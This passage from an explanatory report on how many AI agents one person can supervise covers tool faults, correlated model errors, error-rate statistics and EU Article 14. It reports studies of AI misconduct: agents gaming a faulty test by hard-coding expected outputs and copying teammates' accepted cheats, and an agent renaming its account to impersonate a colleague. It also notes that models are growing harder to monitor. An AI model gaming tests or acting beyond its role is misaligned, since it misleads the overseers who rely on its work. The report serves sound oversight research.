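A **broken tool** can mislead many agents in the same way. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately introduced faults into tools used by six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of runs where nothing was wrong. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. If an exchange-rate service gave Dana's twenty agents the wrong rate, about eight might use it without comment, given the 59% detection rate. Because the agents are copies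 of one model, all twenty might instead miss the error.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited a collection of scientific tools and found 91 failures in which a tool appeared to work but left out information or functions without warning.

**Copies of one model** also tend to make the same mistakes, so they make poor checks on one another. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of errors match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, then N agents are worth only this many independent ones:

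$$\text{effective number} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a hundred would be worth only about 1.5. Suppose an agent and the copy that checks it each misjudge 10% of payments. If their mistakes were independent, both would misjudge the same payment about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.68, this would happen about 7% of the time, so the checker would miss most of the agent's errors.

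Using a model from another company may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures exaggerate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides better evidence from simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weaker models from the same company.

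### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also copy bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent could pass only by writing code that produced the faulty test's expected answer, which the instructions forbade.

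In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

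In one experiment, rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A supervisor who catches bad work may also need to remove it from anywhere other agents can read it.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. When the honest agents that Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

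These results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary workplaces. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

Switching to a new agent may limit the damage. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

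### What automated checks can take over

Agents are easier to check than shoppers or cars in some ways. Software can record every step an agent takes, and a supervisor can pause the agent, return to an earlier point and try again. Tests can check the result, and another model can review a record that would take a person hours to read.

Tests can make up for an agent's failure to notice its own mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' coding runs, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. In computer-use tasks, which gave less feedback, agents usually noticed their mistake but recovered only 19% of the time.

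However, tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 agent runs and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code could pass its tests despite a security flaw. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a working agent system for eight weeks. Its thousands of tests and other checks stopped 87% of past incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new kinds, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

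A second model checks work better when it is told to look for faults. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to find bugs instead of judging whether the code was correct, the share of failed solutions that got a confident pass fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave the same change 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

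Finding where a long run went wrong is harder. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in each run, and even the best model found it in fewer than a third of the coding and computer-use runs. A much smaller model they trained for the job did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 82% to 90% on one computer-use benchmark, but only from 76% to 78% on a coding benchmark.

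Pausing and replaying have limits too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat a payment it has already made. It also describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name. Restoring the agent to just before its mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the study's 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

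Monitoring software can also watch an agent and trigger a human review when it detects something worrying (UK AI Security Institute, *Technical primer*, 2026). But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the same institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An employer who relies on a monitor to assign more agents to each person should therefore keep measuring how much the monitor catches, especially after changing models.

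### Which tasks resemble which kind of supervision?

Supervising an AI agent is more like remote assistance when problems make the agent stop or fail a test, a person can resolve them quickly, and waiting does no harm. It is more like watching for shoplifting when bad work looks like good work and someone has to spot it without being alerted.

| Agent task | Closer to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
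| Fix a bug in a separate copy of well-tested software | Remote assistance | Failed tests expose many mistakes, and users aren't affected yet |
| Search for flights and propose one | Remote assistance | The traveller can judge the proposal before anything changes |
| Match invoices to orders, with payments held until evening | Remote assistance for mismatches | A mismatch stops the agent, but false matches still need sampling |
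| Research a point of law | Watching for shoplifting | A plausible error may be visible only to a qualified reader |
| Clear space on a live server | Watching for shoplifting | Deleting the wrong folder can look like success |
| Set prices and offer discounts | Watching for shoplifting | A bad sale goes through like any other |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise explains that agents do well in software because programs can check their output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. Long-range plans are even harder to check, because there may be no right answer to compare them with and early errors affect everything that follows.

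*Regulating AI Agents* describes an agent that fits the last row of the table. Anthropic had it run an office vending machine, and it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It didn't recognise that people were exploiting its prices, so a supervisor who waited for it to ask for help would have had no reason to step in. A rule that blocked any sale below cost until a person approved it would have made the agent ask for help before many of those losses.

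## How many AI agents can one person oversee?

Published figures run from about two agents per person to 50, and nobody appears to have tested any of them by counting the errors that got through. A calculation based on the supervisor's time gives a similar range, from about two agents if the person checks every finished task to about 52 if the person checks one in a hundred. To choose a ratio within that range, an employer has to measure how often its agents make mistakes and how often its staff catch them.

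### The claimed ratios

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed the "human-agent ratio" as a new measure for companies. It warned that too few agents per person would waste capacity, while too many would overwhelm people's judgment and could burn them out. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) told firms to decide who reviews their agents' performance. Neither report suggests what the ratio should be. The 2026 report found 15 times as many active agents in Microsoft 365 as a year earlier, but an agent counts as active if it runs just once in four weeks, so the work of supervising them may have grown much less.

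McKinsey's *The agentic organization* says that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents running a whole process, such as signing up a customer or closing a company's books. That is 20 to 25 agents per person if the larger team has the larger group of agents, and anywhere from 10 to 50 otherwise. McKinsey bases this on "our experience" and gives no data on errors or on how much of the work people check. Each agent may do one small step and spend most of the day idle, which would make supervising 25 of them easier than it sounds. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI*, which draws on more than 50 projects, reports that some companies have rehired people where agents failed.

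In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulated software teams and assumed that monitoring one agent takes 2.5 hours of a developer's 40-hour week, so 16 agents would fill the week. Good documentation might cut the monitoring time by 34% or 40%, which would raise the limit to 24 or 27 agents. Herbold acknowledges that no data exist yet on how long monitoring takes.

A developer with 16 agents would have no time left to help the ones that get stuck. In the middle scenario of Herbold's simulation, an agent working constantly could build 178 small features a week and would need two hours of help with 2% of them. That adds up to about seven hours a week per agent, so a developer could keep up with only about four busy agents. But the scenario has only 12 new features a week, so 16 agents would be idle nearly all the time. Because only AI reviewers and automated tests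 find bugs in the simulation, it can't show how many mistakes a developer with 16 agents would catch.

Herbold took the rate at which agents ask for help, 1% to 3%, from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents. In those sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. A forecast based only on the agent's requests may therefore leave out most of the supervisor's work.

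The lowest figures come from people who already run several agents. For example, most of the Microsoft developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that no one yet knows the correct threshold for involving a person, especially when operators supervise many agents at once. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that such questions are still open because most research on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

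### An estimate from the supervisor's time

An employer can make its own estimate by dividing the minutes a supervisor has in an hour by the minutes each agent needs:

$$N = \frac{60u}{a\,(e\,t_e + s\,t_r)}$$

Here N is the number of agents, u is the share of the hour the supervisor can use, and a is the number of tasks each agent finishes per hour. The agents escalate a share e of their tasks, and each escalation takes t_e minutes. The supervisor reviews a share s of the tasks, and each review takes t_r minutes.

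Suppose a supervisor should be busy no more than 70% of the time, or 42 minutes of each hour. Suppose also that each agent finishes two tasks an hour and escalates 10% of them, and that the supervisor reviews 10% of tasks. If an escalation takes three minutes and a review takes ten, an average task needs 0.3 minutes for escalations and one minute for review. Each agent then needs 2.6 minutes of the supervisor's time per hour, so one person could oversee about 16 agents (42 ÷ 2.6).

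Suppose also that 2% of tasks contain a silent error and that a reviewer who checks such a task catches the error half the time.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Agents per person | Silent errors passed per hour | Share of tasks with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 10% | 16 | 0.6 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 52 | 2.1 | 1.99% |

These inputs are illustrative. The review time and catch rate roughly match those in the experiment with 36 people and a coding agent, but they could be very different for other kinds of work.

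The last two columns rise at different rates because a higher ratio can save money in two ways. If a firm has a fixed amount of work and employs fewer supervisors, reviewing 10% of tasks instead of all of them lets nearly twice as many errors through. If it keeps its supervisors and gives each of them more agents, that higher error rate applies to eight times as much work, so errors rise 15-fold. To keep errors at 0.04 an hour with 16 agents, the share of tasks with a silent error would have to fall from 2% to about 0.13%.

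*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses fields such as patent examination and court filings, argues that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters where mistakes can do great harm. More accurate AI can still cause more failures if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. An employer should therefore track errors per hour as well as per task.

Reviewing every task is expensive, though. With these inputs, a reviewer checks an average of 100 tasks to catch one error, which takes 1,000 minutes, or about 24 hours of paid time at 70% utilisation. At £30 an hour, catching each error costs about £700. That is worth spending to catch a £50,000 duplicate payment, but not a misfiled receipt.

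Randomly checking 10% of tasks stops only 5% of silent errors, so random checks are mainly useful for measuring how common the errors are. Checking the riskiest tasks can stop more. If the riskiest 10% of tasks contained 80% of the errors, a person with 16 agents who checked those tasks would let errors through in 1.2% of all tasks instead of 1.9%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, and automated rules for low-risk ones. The employer would still need random checks to measure the overall error rate, because a sample of only risky tasks can't show it.

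### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the number of agents per person.

| Change | Review everything | Review 10% | Review 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 16 | 52 |
| Agents finish four tasks an hour, not two | 1.0 | 8 | 26 |
| A review takes 20 minutes, not 10 | 1.0 | 9 | 42 |
| Agents escalate 20% of tasks, not 10% | 2.0 | 13 | 30 |
| An escalation takes 15 minutes, not 3 | 1.8 | 8 | 13 |
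| The person spends a minute preparing each task | 1.9 | 9 | 15 |
| The person is busy 60% of the time, not 70% | 1.7 | 14 | 45 |

However much the person overseeing an agent reviews, an agent that finishes twice as many tasks creates twice as much of every kind of work for them. At the speed Herbold assumed, about 4.5 features an hour, a person who reviewed everything for ten minutes couldn't keep up with even one agent.

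Review time matters most when the person checks a large share of the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. These tasks have high values of a and t_r in the formula.

When a person checks very little of the agents' work, the number of agents they can oversee depends mainly on escalations and preparation. The formula leaves out preparation, and adding one minute of it per task cuts the highest estimate from 52 agents to 15. One person can therefore oversee more than about 20 agents only if tasks arrive almost ready to start, as invoices do.

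With the original inputs, the formula also shows how much work a person could review at each of the claimed ratios.

| Claim | Agents per person | Share of tasks the person could review |
|---|---|---|
| Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues | 2 to 4 | All to half |
| Herbold's limits | 16, 24 or 27 | 10%, 6% or 5% |
| McKinsey's range | 10 to 50 | 18% to 1% |

The claims look less contradictory when stated this way. A developer who reads most of what three agents write may be as busy as a manager who checks a few percent of what 25 agents produce, but the developer is much more likely to catch silent errors.

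Like fan-out, the formula ignores silent errors, so it gives the number of agents a person has time to oversee, however bad the agents' work is. SWE-chat illustrates the risk of such errors. When users left the coding entirely to the agent, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent both wrote code. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of software, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

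### What a clean record proves

If a firm fully checks n tasks and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It works because, if the true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n × p is about 3.

By this rule, 300 tasks checked without an error show that the error rate is below about 1%, and about 30,000 show that it is below 1 in 10,000. One person would need about four years to check 30,000 tasks, at ten minutes each and 70% utilisation. A single error among them would raise the number of tasks needed to about 47,000. Direct checking can therefore rule out common errors with fairly little work, but it can seldom show that very rare errors are rare enough. For those, a firm needs limits on the damage, such as a maximum payment.

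The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the firm needs about 60,000 tasks with no errors found, instead of 30,000.

Only checked tasks count towards n. Suppose a firm's agents complete 30,000 tasks without a reported problem, but staff reviewed only 1% of them. Then n is 300, and the firm can rule out only error rates above about 1%, or above about 2% if reviewers catch half the errors. The lack of a reported problem doesn't show that an unchecked task was done correctly. Customers may complain about some errors, but a supplier who is paid twice might not.

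The checked tasks also have to represent the work the firm wants to hand over. Reviewers should choose them at random, since the tasks that agents escalate aren't typical. A record on routine invoices can't justify a higher ratio of agents to people for contract disputes. A new model or a changed tool can make the old record irrelevant. Thirty thousand tasks from one week are weaker evidence than the same number spread over a year, because a fault that affects every agent at once might not have occurred that week.

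*Near misses*, errors caught before they did harm, do count. If Dana, the clerk with the invoice agents, stops a duplicate payment, the office loses nothing, but the agent has still made the error. If she catches half of all errors, each one she stops suggests that another got through. An office that recorded only its losses would miss this warning, and would look safest when its reviewers were catching the most errors.

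Suppose reviewers find six errors in 600 randomly chosen tasks and catch half of all errors. The best estimate is 12 errors, or 2% of tasks. Because reviewers found so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.4%. A firm should plan for the upper end of that range if underestimating the rate would do serious harm.

### Turning an error rate into a ratio

Suppose the firm allows silent errors to get through in no more than 1% of tasks. The other inputs stay the same, and reviewers choose tasks at random and catch half the errors in the tasks they review. The measured error rate then determines what share of tasks they must review, and the formula gives the ratio.

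| Tasks with a silent error before review | Share to review | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% | Reviewing everything isn't enough | None |
| 2% | 100% | 2 |
| 1.5% | 67% | 3 |
| 1.2% | 33% | 6 |
| 1.1% | 18% | 10 |
| 1% or less | 1%, to keep measuring | 52 |

Small changes in the error rate can therefore justify large changes in the number of agents per person. If a software update raised the rate from 1.1% to 1.5%, the firm would have to cut the number from ten to three. But it could take thousands of checks to detect an increase that small. A firm that assigns each person as many agents as its data allow may have far too many per person for months before it finds out.

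Reviewers who catch more errors can also oversee more agents. If a clearer screen helped them catch 80% of the errors in the tasks they review instead of 50%, a firm with a 1.5% error rate could meet the same target by reviewing 42% of tasks instead of 67%. Each person could then oversee about four or five agents instead of three.

### How to change the ratio

A firm can start with few enough agents that one person can review all their work, about two in the example. During this trial it should measure the formula's inputs, including preparation time. The figures will be better if the trial lasts a few weeks and includes a busy time, such as the end of the month.

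The next step is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A small test gives only a rough answer. If they catch 20 out of 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%. The planted errors should be rare, because people catch a larger share of problems when problems are common. The firm must also make sure that no planted payment can leave its account.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying the firm's own past near misses. Someone first judges the old cases with plenty of time, to establish the right answers. Reviewers then judge the same cases at their normal workload, and comparing their decisions with those answers shows how much they miss. The framework also recommends tracking how long each approval takes and how long requests wait. If reviewers start approving similar tasks much faster, they may have stopped reading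 them.

The formula uses averages, so the firm should then rehearse a surge in demand. If all 16 agents need help at once and each request takes three minutes, the last agent waits 45 minutes. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compares a person's response time with how long the action can still be undone. If the bank can recall a payment only within half an hour, one person can handle about ten simultaneous requests in time, however low the average workload is. A second rehearsal could give every agent in a test system the same wrong exchange rate. This error produces no requests for help, so the firm should measure how long it takes someone to notice it and stop all the agents.

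If these results are good enough, the firm can raise the ratio in small steps, for example from two agents to four, and repeat the tests each time. The catch rate may fall as the ratio rises, because reviewers with more agents have less time for each task and more to keep track of. The firm should decide beforehand what results would justify the next step and how many tasks it must check, or it may raise the ratio because of good results that were due to chance. It should also avoid changing the model and the ratio at the same time, since it couldn't tell which change had caused a problem.

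*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares this gradual approach to supervising an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of work instead of one assessment at the start. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can hold an AI agent accountable for its mistakes. It also fails when a supplier updates the model, which is like suddenly replacing the apprentice.

After a serious incident or near miss, the firm should lower the ratio at once and review all similar work until it understands the cause. If staff workload exceeds the limit for any other reason, under the framework the firm should slow the agents, pause those with low-priority work or add reviewers. Each of these reduces output, so a firm that hasn't agreed on the rule beforehand may be tempted to ask its reviewers to hurry.

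The cause of an incident determines what the firm should change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that the record of a failed run often contains early evidence of the error, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An incident report should therefore record where the error began and whether any sign of it was visible before the harm. If a sign was visible, an automatic check might catch similar errors without taking more of the supervisor's time. Otherwise, the firm may need more human review and fewer agents per person.

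An agent can also appear responsible for a failure it didn't cause. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels mostly identified other agents as the cause. A firm that relied on such labels might replace a working agent and leave the real fault unfixed.

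Firms can't yet get much of this evidence from one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that public databases mostly record dramatic failures that are already known. They seldom include the subtler mistakes that companies find internally, which would be the most useful for setting a ratio.

### What Article 14 requires

No law appears to limit how many AI agents one person may oversee, although Long Beach has such a limit for self-checkout stations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead sets out what people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. *The CASE Framework* (2026) summarises these abilities as interpreting the system, intervening and overriding it. Under the article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

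The article specifies a number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule sets the number of people per decision, so it doesn't limit how many systems each person oversees.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the rules won't cover many agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but a system is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Dana's invoice agents probably wouldn't be high-risk, but an agent that decides university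 admissions probably would.

A high ratio could still make it hard to comply with Article 14. A person who oversees 52 admissions agents and reviews 1% of their decisions can override a wrong rejection, but will almost never see one. *The CASE Framework* argues that without tools such as automated triage, a human in the loop is merely "a compliance artifact". *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further, arguing that the person legally responsible for even one agent already cannot keep up with how fast and how often it acts.

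Article 14 doesn't set a ratio, so employers can match the number of agents per supervisor to the work, but the duty is harder to enforce than a self-checkout law. An inspector would need to know how many errors the supervisors catch and how quickly they can stop an agent, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum standard for either.
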